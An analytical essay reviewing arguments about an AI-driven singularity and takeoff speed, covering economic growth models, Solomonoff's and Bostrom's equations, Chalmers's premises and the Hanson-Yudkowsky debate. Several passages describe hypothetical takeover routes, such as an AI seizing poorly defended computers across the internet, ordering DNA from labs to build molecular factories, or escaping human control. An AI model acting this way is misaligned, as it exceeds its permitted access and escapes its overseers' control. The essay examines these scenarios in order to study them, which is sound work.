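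The doubling time also varied with the model. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) gave one month to four years. Econlib (2008) quotes a 2008 article in which growth speeds up 60 to 250 times, cutting the doubling time from 15 years to between a week and a month. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months. Starting from the hypothetical 6.3 years gives a range closer to the article's.

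Hanson predicts a jump to a faster steady growth rate, whereas the curves of von Foerster, Kremer and Roodman go to infinity. If output doubled every two weeks, it would grow 67 million-fold in a year, but the doubling time would stay at two weeks until growth hit a limit or a new growth mode began. As Roodman points out, Hanson's jumps to ever faster modes would also produce a singularity if they never stopped, because each era would take a small fraction of the time of the one before. Hanson thought it unreasonable to expect an infinite series of jumps, and thought growth would probably reach physical limits within a few decades of the next transition.

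The record favours steps over a smooth hyperbola, though not decisively. Hanson's combination of growth modes had an average error of 1.7%, against 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, which went to infinity in 2004. But his model had eight adjustable parameters, compared with three for the hyperbola. Roodman found that growth was unexpectedly fast in the nineteenth century and unexpectedly steady in recent decades. This is better evidence for steps, because he used a model built on the assumption that growth has none.

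Hanson also checked what his method would have predicted in 1900. A simple sum of four exponentials, fitted to earlier data, forecast that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. The model behind the table, which he preferred, forecast only 22-fold growth. Neither result tests his main prediction, that there will be another transition of similar size. He based that prediction on two economic transitions, or three counting the evolution of brains, which are too few to show how much the next one might differ.

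### How much anyone knows about ancient growth

All these fits depend on figures for periods that left almost no records. Kremer took his earliest population estimates from a single 1960 article. Hanson described them as forty-year-old speculations and replaced them with estimates from genetics. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson called the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras "pretty poor".

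Estimates of ancient output depend on estimates of population. Hanson used the output series of the economic historian Brad DeLong, as did Johansen and Sornette. DeLong calculated early output from population by assuming that income per person was close to subsistence, so it is unsurprising that population and output give similar dates.

Ben Garfinkel made the most thorough criticism in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He checked the sources of the population estimates and looked at newer archaeological data. He found that the figures for early farming societies were extremely unreliable. The better figures showed little sign that growth had been speeding up in proportion to the size of the economy. Growth rose around the Industrial Revolution, but a single transition explains this at least as well as a hyperbolic trend lasting ten thousand years.

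If Garfinkel is right, the curves are much weaker evidence for a coming singularity, because a hyperbola fitted across one big jump will reach infinity soon after the jump, regardless of what happened before. His criticism weakens Hanson's argument less, since it leaves one of Hanson's transitions intact. But one transition is a very poor basis for estimating the size and timing of the next.

### Nordhaus's tests

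The economist William Nordhaus avoided the ancient data by asking whether the modern US economy shows the signs that should precede a singularity. In his model, published in 2021, growth takes off only if information technology can replace other goods and inputs easily enough.

One test is whether people spend a growing share of their money on information goods as these get cheaper. They will if information goods are good substitutes for everything else, and the whole economy will eventually grow as fast as computing. If they are poor substitutes, spending shifts towards things that improve slowly, such as personal care, and these hold growth back. Nordhaus found that substitution was too weak for a takeoff.

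The other tests concern production. If machines can easily replace workers, growth in productivity and in capital relative to output should accelerate, but Nordhaus found neither acceleration. Capital should also receive a rising share of income, and computers and software should make up a rising share of capital. Both shares were rising, but so slowly that extrapolating them put the singularity roughly a century away.

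Later work on productivity has mostly strengthened his negative result. Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, notes that income per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2022) goes further, arguing that productivity rises by roughly the same amount each year rather than exponentially, so the percentage growth rate falls as the level rises. The yearly increase has become larger a few times, most recently around 1930. In *Is Growth Additive?* (2026), Jones, López-Salido and Philippon found strong evidence for this pattern across countries and periods, even when their statistical method started with a bias against it.

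Nordhaus's tests can detect a singularity that approaches gradually through the spread of information technology, but they would give little warning of a jump like Hanson's. In Hanson's illustration, a new growth mode becomes noticeable in 2041, when the growth rate is only 6% higher than before, so growth of 3% would become 3.2%. In 2040 the increase is less than 0.4%. No economist could distinguish either increase from an ordinary fluctuation, but by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

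## Yudkowsky, Chalmers and Bostrom: AI that improves itself

The event Good described in 1965 begins with a single machine that is better than people at designing machines, so economic statistics would give little warning of it. Good was certain that an intelligence explosion would follow, and he expected such a machine by 2000, as the philosopher David Chalmers notes in *The Singularity* (2010). Good did not work out how much better each machine would be than the last, or how long it would take to build. Later writers tried to fill these gaps, and they disagree mainly about whether improvements get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them.

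### Solomonoff's equations

The machine-learning pioneer Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, worked out an early numerical version. He supposed that AI systems as good as human computer scientists would join the effort to make computing cheaper. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, with c = 1 for the humans alone. Let x be the computing power a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and R the yearly spending on artificial researchers. R = 1 is enough to add a second community in a year at starting prices. Then

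dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Spending adds researchers, and adds more of them as computing gets cheaper. Computing power per dollar grows at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set A at (ln 2)/4, about 0.173, so that prices halve every four years while only humans do the work. Combining the equations gives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because of the c² term, the community becomes infinite at a definite date for any positive R. The time this takes is the integral of 1/[A(c² − 1)/2 + R] from c = 1 to infinity.

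| R | Solomonoff's figure (years) | By integration (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.52 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.00 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.38 |

In Solomonoff's figures, which Sandberg repeats, cutting the spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long. The waits are all slightly too long, perhaps because Solomonoff calculated them in small steps, but the error hardly matters.

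Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost $10 million in 1985 and would cost $10,000 forty years later. Ten thousand artificial scientists would then cost $100 million, and spending $10 million a year gives R = 0.1. With that value, the community reaches twice its original size after 5.3 years, ten times after 9.8 and a hundred times after 10.9, about six weeks before the equations make it infinite. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, but thought hundredfold growth in those eleven years very likely. He compared the effect to presenting relativity, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and computers to the world in a single year.

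His hardware forecast was good. If prices have halved every two and a half years since Carlsmith's figure for 2020, $10,000 bought about 4 × 10^14 operations per second in 2025, within a factor of three of what Carlsmith thought was probably enough. But the eleven years start only when the software exists. Solomonoff thought the software depended on a general theory of problem solving, which might take one to fifty years.

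### Yudkowsky in 1996

In November 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then seventeen, put forward a simpler argument on the Extropians mailing list, an online forum for enthusiasts of future technology. Computing speed doubles every two years. If the designers are themselves programs, they speed up along with their computers, so each doubling takes two years of their subjective time. After programs reach human level, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next one year, and the next six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, speed becomes infinite four years after programs reach human level.

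Hanson had already objected that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky answered that this recursive version of Moore's law could overcome any increase in a task's difficulty. That is wrong, because if each doubling of speed takes three times as much work as the one before, progress slows, with successive doublings taking 2, 3, 4.5 and 6.75 years.

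Hanson also asked why computing power should double every two subjective years at all. William Kitchen, another member of the list, replied that computers already helped to design computers, by simulating circuits and laying out chips, and that the number of human designers had grown considerably. The doubling time of about two years therefore depended on growing effort. Kitchen expected intelligent machines to shorten it, perhaps to a new constant value. His point about growing effort is a strong objection, because if effort has to keep growing just to hold the doubling time steady, designers who work twice as fast will not halve it.

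The next day, in *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) announced an essay called *Staring into the Singularity*. According to Chalmers, it predicted a singularity by 2021, based on extrapolated hardware trends.

### Seed AI

Three years later, in *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed building a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself, then use the added intelligence to redesign itself again. He thought source code was the natural domain for such a program. People have a visual cortex for seeing but no comparable brain region for programming, so an AI with the equivalent of one might outdo them at code while still being worse at most other things.

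Yudkowsky's best existing example was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had done well at game-playing and circuit design. But Solomonoff had reported in 1985 that Lenat could not get Eurisko to devise good rules of thumb for improving itself, which a seed AI must be able to do.

Yudkowsky wanted to finish by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He set these dates as deadlines, not forecasts, because he feared that weapons built with nanotechnology would otherwise destroy humanity. He planned an open-source project supported by a new industry of AI programming tools, and guessed that about $100,000 would be enough to start. After he helped found the Singularity Institute in July 2000, he switched to a small private team because he had come to think a seed AI might need fewer resources.

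Neither the seed AI nor the weapons arrived by 2010. Yudkowsky was right that programmers would want AI tools, and writing code is now one of AI's main uses. But he expected a mind to require a great deal of brilliant, original design, and rejected the idea that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware or knowledge would be enough. Developers have since made most of their progress by using fairly simple learning methods with enormous amounts of computing power and data.

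He later asked readers to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. He also stopped predicting dates. His first essay had set the singularity for 2021. In December of that year he published *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a dialogue that criticises Moravec for the same kind of hardware extrapolation. He argued that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about intelligence, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Only the first of these follows a regular trend. He thought people could predict that such AI would come eventually, but could hardly ever predict the timing of something so new more than about two years ahead.

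*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Yudkowsky's record suggests a bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions, and that the case for a fast takeoff still had significant gaps in the early 2000s. A commenter replied that anyone who does pioneering work will have a mixed record, and that people with cleaner records have mostly avoided big claims. The two points are compatible. Yudkowsky's early dates are a reason to distrust his confidence, but the argument about self-improvement does not depend on them.

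### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers set the argument out so that critics would have to say which step they rejected. By AI he meant a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and by AI+ one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
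3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.
4. So there will be AI++.

Each line of Chalmers's argument holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. Chalmers did not count every obstacle as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion trivial. He took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades. He would have been surprised by human-level AI before 2040 but thought it more likely than not by 2100.

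Chalmers offered two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. He measured intelligence purely by behaviour, which let him set aside whether a machine would be conscious, because an unconscious system that behaved superintelligently would still transform the world.

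The second premise relies on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation is not obviously extendible either, because a perfect copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning is extendible if developers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. They have done both repeatedly since 2010, so this premise looks stronger now than when Chalmers wrote. A critic would have to argue that the method stops working near human level, but it would be quite a coincidence if evolution had stopped right at that limit.

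The third premise is Good's argument. Suppose people build AI₁, which is more intelligent than they are by some ratio. If AI₁ can build an AI₂ that exceeds it by the same ratio, and so on, enough steps will lead to AI++. J. S. Hall points out that being able to build an equal is not enough. A human might build a machine as intelligent as a human, which could build another of the same level, and so on without any increase in intelligence.

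Chalmers therefore needs what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the starting point. If the gains shrink more slowly, running 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, intelligence has no ceiling, but a hundredfold increase takes about 6 × 10^19 generations.

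Speed is much less important, as another of Chalmers's examples shows. He imagined that each generation takes two subjective years to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. After ten generations and just under four years, the machines are 1,024 times as fast but only 2.6 times as intelligent. If physics then prevented any further increase in speed, each later generation would take about 17 hours, and the remaining 39 would take four weeks. A limit on speed therefore barely delays the outcome, provided that each generation is still 10% more intelligent than the last.

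Chalmers supported the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. The difference in their design ability is small on the scale of possible minds, but Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance. This shows that small differences in ability can have large effects, but not that the effects stay as large at the next step, or that Turing's designs helped anyone create a more capable designer than Turing. Chalmers acknowledged that diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He thought a deliberate decision not to build such systems was more likely to prevent the explosion. However, when he discussed this at West Point, the cadets and staff agreed that the US would not try to prevent it, for fear that a foreign power would achieve it first.

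### Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much more intelligence an AI would get by using its intelligence to obtain faster computers or better algorithms, a quantity that Chalmers's thesis leaves open. He introduced the question with the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split more atoms. The reaction grows by itself if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron (k above 1), and dies away if k is below 1.

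The delay between generations matters as much as k. In Fermi's reactor k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Likewise, an AI that can rewrite its own code or rent more servers would improve faster than one that has to wait for new chip factories, even if each investment brought the same return.

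Yudkowsky described three outcomes. If k is well below 1, the explosion fizzles. In many search problems, each further gain of the same size takes exponentially more computation, so an AI that invests work w might gain only log w. With w = 1,000,000 and logarithms to base 10, the first gain is 6, and reinvesting it raises the total gain to only 6.000003. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the world economy, a view Yudkowsky attributed roughly to Hanson. If k is well above 1 and the returns come quickly, one system may improve itself until humans no longer control events.

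He thought the last outcome most likely, and his main evidence came from human evolution. The evolution from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the evolution from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as it might have if each gain in intelligence were exponentially harder than the last. He also noted that people have never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves bigger or faster brains, so human history may understate what an AI could do.

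The evolutionary evidence counts against the most pessimistic version of the fizzle, at least up to human level, but it is weak evidence about anything higher. It comes from a single line of descent, which had to succeed for anybody to be around to study it. The intelligence that evolution produced also didn't design the next brain, so the record contains no example of this feedback.

In Yudkowsky's illustration of an intelligence explosion, an AI uses up the easy improvements and becomes intelligent enough to work out how proteins fold. It then e-mails DNA sequences to laboratories and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved protein structure prediction, though it did not improve itself and could do little else. Designing a molecular factory is far harder, but the example suggests that narrow systems may reach some of these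 milestones years before any general superintelligence does, giving people time to use the results.

### Bostrom's formula

In 1998 Bostrom had made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of this century. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) pays more attention to how quickly a human-level system would improve, and offers a formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

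Optimization power is the amount of design effort, adjusted for its quality. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply most of the effort. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point at which the system begins to supply most of it.

If effort after the crossover is proportional to the system's intelligence, I, then dI/dt = I/R, where R is recalcitrance. Suppose I starts at 1 and R starts at one year, with time t measured in years. If recalcitrance stays constant, dI/dt = I and intelligence grows exponentially, with I = e^t. If recalcitrance falls in proportion as intelligence rises, R = 1/I and dI/dt = I². Then I = 1/(1 − t), which doubles after six months, doubles again three months later, and becomes infinite at one year.

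The table also includes a slight fall in recalcitrance, which produces the hyperbolic curve described in the first section. Three other cases show rising recalcitrance, as critics of the scenario expect.

| Recalcitrance | dI/dt | Time to a hundredfold gain | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/I | I² | 0.99 years | 1 year |
| 1/I^0.1 | I^1.1 | 3.7 years | 10 years |
| Constant | I | 4.6 years | Never |
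| √I | √I | 18 years | Never |
| I | 1 | 99 years | Never |
| I² | 1/I | 5,000 years | Never |

The slight fall creates a singularity, but it shortens the time to a hundredfold gain by less than a year. Even a moderate rise lengthens that time by more than a decade.

The formula does not predict anything by itself. Researchers can only infer recalcitrance by dividing effort by progress, so some value of it will fit any history of AI. Bostrom therefore needed separate reasons to expect low recalcitrance around human level. He suggested that one missing insight might be holding a system back, that a program able to read with understanding could quickly absorb a library, and that its owners could buy it more hardware. These are good reasons to expect a burst of improvement, but Bostrom's steepest curves require each gain to make the next one easier, and a system gains from reading the library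 only once.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar complaint in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that Chalmers and Bostrom have made an extraordinary claim, that machine intelligence will grow fast enough and for long enough to vastly exceed human intelligence, without giving it enough support. He also gives reasons to expect this growth to slow.

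Good ideas get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Their estimate confirms Kitchen's suspicion that steady progress had depended on growing effort.

However, density rose roughly a millionfold over that period, so the research needed for each doubling grew only as about the fifth root of density. If computing power per dollar follows the same rule in Solomonoff's model with R = 0.1, the model reaches infinity after 14.6 years instead of 11.0. The infinity would disappear only if each doubling of computing power made the next one at least twice as hard. An explosion is therefore possible even if ideas get harder to find, as long as the number of researchers grows fast enough, and cheap artificial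 researchers would make that number grow very fast.

The calculation assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, which overestimates progress if many of them duplicate one another's work. Solomonoff thought the assumption might instead underestimate it. Human scientists communicate slowly, through speech and writing, whereas the parts of one large machine could share everything they knew. He therefore expected a machine with n times the capacity to be much more than n times as productive, though he had no measurements to support this.

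Thorstad's second objection is that bottlenecks limit progress, because a process with several essential parts can go no faster than the slowest part allows. If a tenth of the time spent on AI research goes on experiments that nobody can speed up, even infinitely fast thinking would make the research only ten times as fast. This argument is convincing against infinite speed, and probably against Yudkowsky's more abrupt stories. It is less convincing against very rapid change, because a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of research into a year.

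Yudkowsky answers that an intelligent system would look for ways around a bottleneck. A firm that runs short of one input uses less of it or finds a substitute, whereas uranium bricks do not push out the rod slowing their reaction. An AI could run smaller experiments, choose them better, or learn more from each. How far this can go depends on the bottleneck. Chalmers accepted that most feedback loops in nature eventually run short of energy or some other resource, but he thought the foreseeable energy supply would last for many generations of AI+.

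Thorstad is right that nobody has shown that returns would stay high, but his opponents need less sustained growth than he sometimes implies. Chalmers's argument requires proportional gains in only one kind of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++. At 10% per generation, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations. Getting that far would take a lot of luck if each generation needed a new idea, but much less if the gains came from applying the same method on a larger scale.

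### Whether intelligence is one quantity

All these arguments treat intelligence as a number that can double, but it is not clear that any such number exists. Even in chess, which has one of the few good scales of ability, the rate of progress depends on the measure. The ratings of the best programs rose almost linearly for more than thirty years from the 1980s, while computing power grew exponentially and the algorithms also improved. Judged by ratings, this looks like diminishing returns. The same progress was exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent, because a 100-point lead gives an expected score of 64%, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8 again.

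Chalmers recognized that if his argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first. He therefore restated it without using the concept of intelligence. Let G be any ability that improves the ability to create systems with more of G. Programming is a plausible example, since better programmers can write better programming systems. Let H be an ability that people care about, such as doing science. If a large enough increase in G always increases H, then an explosion in G will cause an explosion in H.

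This version doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, but someone has to show that G and H are connected. Chess programs passed the best humans in the 1990s without getting better at anything else. Chalmers expected programming ability to be more widely useful, and added that an excellent designer doesn't need an ability itself if it can build another system that has it. For example, a programming AI with no talent for chemistry could write a program that is good at it. This works where a computer can easily check the results, but a program for governing a country would have to be tested in a real one.

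## The Hanson-Yudkowsky debate: one project or the whole economy

If AI begins to improve itself, the gains could stay with the project that built it or spread to its rivals, suppliers and customers. Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about this in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, and again in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of the 2011 debate. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for a takeoff that is fast and local.

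Yudkowsky expected one AI system to pass everyone else within weeks or hours, and then to deliver technology that would have taken humans decades. He thought a small team could build it, because he believed that intelligence depends mainly on architecture, the basic design of a mind, and that only a few deep insights were missing, which he guessed in 2011 to be about ten.

Hanson thought ability consists mostly of content, a large body of knowledge, skills and small improvements that people accumulate and share. In a 2010 post he compared minds to cities. Nobody expects a brilliant theorist to design a city so much better than New York that its owners take over the world, because a good city depends on getting many details right, and he thought the same was true of minds. He expected AI to speed up growth enormously, but across a whole economy whose participants trade improvements. He gave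 a less than 1% chance that a single hand-written AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning, and he thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10%.

### Why one project might pull ahead

Yudkowsky argued in *Hard Takeoff* (2008) that takeoff would be fast. He thought self-improvement would either stall or run away, because it would stay at a pace humans could follow only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate.

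Extra computing power could also speed up a system whose progress had nearly stalled. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI running on a thousand processors needs fifty years to make the improvements it has planned, so it takes over poorly defended computers across the internet. If ten thousand times the computing power makes it only ten times as fast, the fifty years become five, and each improvement it makes shortens the wait further.

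Readers objected that the simplest feedback equation, dy/dt = my, allows any growth rate m, so there is no sharp line between a stall and an explosion. One added that if nobody can calculate the trajectory, nobody can rule out a six-month takeoff. Yudkowsky answered that people can know a target is small without knowing where a shot will land, and that the speeds humans could keep up with are a small part of the possible range. His answer is less convincing because the process is tied to human speeds. People do all the work at the start, as another commenter pointed out, and would go on supplying the parts for some time.

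Yudkowsky expected a local takeoff because AI projects in 2008 had almost nothing in common. He argued that an AI could edit its own code far more easily than it could adapt the change for a system built on different principles. He thought even two AIs with the same design would struggle to share what they had learned, because each would have formed its own concepts. Hanson replied that most technologies begin in many styles and then converge, as cars did after the steam-powered models. Once AI designs converged, he said, improvements would spread easily.

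### Brains, farms and factories

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. The two species share about 95% of their DNA, and the human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of human size. Yet only humans build nuclear reactors. A few changes in brain architecture apparently made an enormous difference, and chimpanzees didn't share the gains.

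Hanson thought the chimpanzees didn't share in humans' gains because species can't easily exchange genes. Humans can copy one another's ideas, so inventors keep only a limited advantage. Yudkowsky replied that humans would be in the chimpanzees' position with an AI, because they couldn't install its better algorithms in their own brains. Hanson then asked why the improvements wouldn't spread to other AIs. This was the most important question in the debate, and Yudkowsky's answer depended on AI designs remaining very different from one another.

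Human history doesn't settle whether architecture or content matters more. A chimpanzee can't become an engineer however much it is taught, which supports Yudkowsky. But humans made stone tools for a very long time before they built anything like a reactor, which required knowledge accumulated over many generations. In 2011 Hanson argued that a group of humans with somewhat better brains, left alone in a forest, would still lose to modern society.

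Hanson relied more on farming and industry. In his data, the arrival of humans, farming and industry each raised the growth rate by a broadly similar factor. Humans displaced their rivals, but farming and industry benefited many groups besides the first to adopt them. He attributed this difference mainly to information leaking more easily. Yudkowsky thought farming mattered chiefly because it led to writing and to people who could specialise in thinking. He compared self-improving AI only with the origin of life, when one self-copying molecule, or a small set of them, gave rise to all living things.

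Hanson tried to draw a prediction from Yudkowsky's view. If changes to the process of improvement matter most, the biggest accelerations in history should coincide with inventions such as sex, writing and science. He thought perhaps two of five major events in the fossil record fitted. Writing can hardly have caused farming, which began thousands of years earlier. Hanson added that few people could write and that what they wrote did little to help farmers. Yudkowsky said that Hanson had read too much into his remarks. That answer weakened his case, because if past changes of this kind didn't produce the great accelerations, they are poor evidence that the next one will.

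Hanson's evidence is also thin, because it consists of a handful of past transitions. He gave a probability of a quarter to a half that the series would not continue roughly as before.

### The record of firms and of AI software

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool to test the idea of a project that improves its own tools. The company keeps its best tools to itself and uses them to make better ones, until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was that of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better ones, and in 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that even brilliant tools need thousands of small improvements from a large community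 of users.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools never improved the brains of the people using them, so the feedback was weak. The objection to the comparison is fair, but it leaves him without an example of a firm that did what he expected.

Carl Shulman, a researcher and guest contributor, offered a more economic version of UberTool. In it, one company is the first to build uploads cheap enough to replace human workers. It could sell them, but buyers might copy the design. If it kept them secret and used them as researchers, it would get far more research for its money than any rival. Hanson replied that using a worker yourself costs whatever you could have earned by renting that worker out. The economist James Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow all the money it needed to catch up. These replies weaken the financial argument for secrecy but don't remove it,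 because a rival that borrowed enough to hire staff and keep working would still lack the secret design.

Hanson and Yudkowsky's sharpest disagreement about AI software was over Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat's staff wrote down common-sense facts by hand for a computer to reason with. Lenat had concluded from his earlier program Eurisko that AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little, and Hanson found this plausible. Yudkowsky thought Cyc knew almost nothing. He proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random string and seeing what the program could still do. Deep Blue would play chess just as well, he argued, but most of Cyc's supposed knowledge would turn out to be only labels.

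### What would refute each side

Neither man named a result that would make him give up his view, but their arguments imply some. Hanson's view would fail if a small group turned a modest lead in general ability into dominance before anyone else could react. Sudden advances in a single narrow field wouldn't refute it, since he had always allowed for them.

Yudkowsky expected the decisive jump to come when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite a standard textbook. He would be wrong if AIs reached that point and kept improving at only a moderate pace, with rivals close behind. Gradual progress before that point is much weaker evidence against his theory, so the theory is hard to test in advance.

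### Christiano's test

Hanson had tied his case partly to uploads, which now look much further off than AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took up the argument for gradual change, which he expected machine learning to bring about. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) reasoned that a slightly worse version of any technology is easier to build than the technology itself. He concluded that someone will build slightly worse AI first, and that it will already transform the world. In his example, AI too weak to make the economy grow 100% a year could make it grow 50% a year, probably some years earlier.

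Under a test he proposed, which AI Impacts quotes, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires average growth of about 19% a year (2^(1/4) − 1), and doubling in one year requires 100%. The latest doubling of world output took 19 years, so even the "slow" outcome would mean doubling in about a fifth of that time. Bostrom reserved "slow" for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries, and would have called this one moderate.

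A LessWrong discussion, *A Slow Takeoff Might Still Look Fast*, gives a simple example of how abrupt a slow takeoff could feel. In the example, AI can replace human work perfectly and its output triples every year. The table adds the assumption that all other output starts at 100 in year 0 and grows 3% a year.

| Year | AI output | Other output | Total | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
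| −4 | 1 | 89 | 90 | |
| −3 | 4 | 92 | 95 | 6% |
| −2 | 11 | 94 | 105 | 11% |
| −1 | 33 | 97 | 130 | 24% |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 53% |
| 1 | 300 | 103 | 403 | 102% |

Output more than doubles in the four years before year 0 and doubles again in the next year, so this takeoff is slow by Christiano's test. But AI's share of world output rises from only about a tenth two years before year 0 to three quarters one year after it. If AI output quadrupled each year instead, the first one-year doubling of total output would begin when AI produced about half as much as the rest of the economy. Total output would have grown by only about two thirds in the previous four years, so the takeoff would count as fast. Christiano later put the chance of a fast takeoff in this sense at about 30%.

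Christiano's test measures economic output, which may lag well behind AI's abilities. If companies took years to adopt AI while laboratories kept improving it, the takeoff could count as fast even though those abilities had risen smoothly. An AI could also escape human control before it had much effect on output. The test therefore distinguishes economic forecasts well but would give poor warning of Yudkowsky's scenario.

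### The record up to late 2026

Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. Nobody builds leading AI systems from hand-written facts, and by 2011 Hanson had conceded that Cyc might have the wrong content or format. But *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the debate's predictions, argues that Hanson was closer on computing power. Yudkowsky had estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as clever as a human's. Hanson expected advanced AI to need vast content and computing resources, which is roughly what developers have used. Yudkowsky has since suggested that they needed so much computing power because they lacked better ideas, which may be true, but he had expected somebody to have those ideas.

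Hanson and Yudkowsky can each claim to have been partly right about general systems trained on vast data. Language models learn from a large share of everything humans have written, so, as Hanson said, accumulated content matters a great deal. But they absorb it through one fairly simple architecture that works across many subjects. Yudkowsky argued that GPT-3 was even further from Hanson's position than his own had been, because it generalised more widely and with less complexity than he had expected. The 2023 review found no clear prediction of this in his side of the debate, though he had said that an AI able to do advanced research in one field could learn many other jobs. He has also accepted that developers might reach human level or beyond by scaling up, without the recursive self-improvement he once thought necessary.

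In 2017 Yudkowsky claimed another success when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. He took this as evidence that centuries of accumulated human skill were worth little. Hanson considered it very weak evidence, since Go is a narrow task. His reply has held up fairly well. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a more complicated game with hidden information, started by learning from human games, and language models depend far more heavily on human writing.

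Hanson's prediction about convergence has held up best. Most leading developers now use versions of the same architecture, the transformer, and an improvement to it can help with language, speech and images. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI compete closely, and none has kept a long lead. The best models with freely downloadable weights come from Chinese companies and are some months behind. Progress is still far more concentrated than in Hanson's picture of a whole economy improving together, because only a few companies can afford to train the strongest models.

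These companies have also found a compromise between Shulman's secrecy and Hanson's trade: they sell the use of their models but keep the weights private. Rivals can still train on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* described hobbyists doing this in 2023, using text from GPT-4 to improve versions of LLaMA, a smaller model from Meta.

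The limits on copying fit Yudkowsky's side better. Although ideas and methods spread easily, the learned contents of two unrelated models are still hard to combine directly. Engineers can sometimes combine models by averaging their weights, but commenters on the 2023 review pointed out that this generally requires models that share a starting point and early training. Developers mostly train new models from scratch instead of merging existing ones.

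A delay of a few months in copying an advance matters more when the leader is improving faster. Suppose rivals always need three months to copy an advance. If the leader's ability doubles every year, it is never more than about 19% ahead. If it doubles every week, the leader is 13 doublings, or about 8,000 times, ahead by the time the copy is working. Hanson recognised this in 2008, when he wrote that the hardest part of Yudkowsky's scenario to believe was growth much faster than other teams could react to. The close competition in AI in 2026 is good evidence that advances spread to rivals at the current pace of progress, but this would do little to stop one project from pulling far ahead if progress became a hundred times faster.

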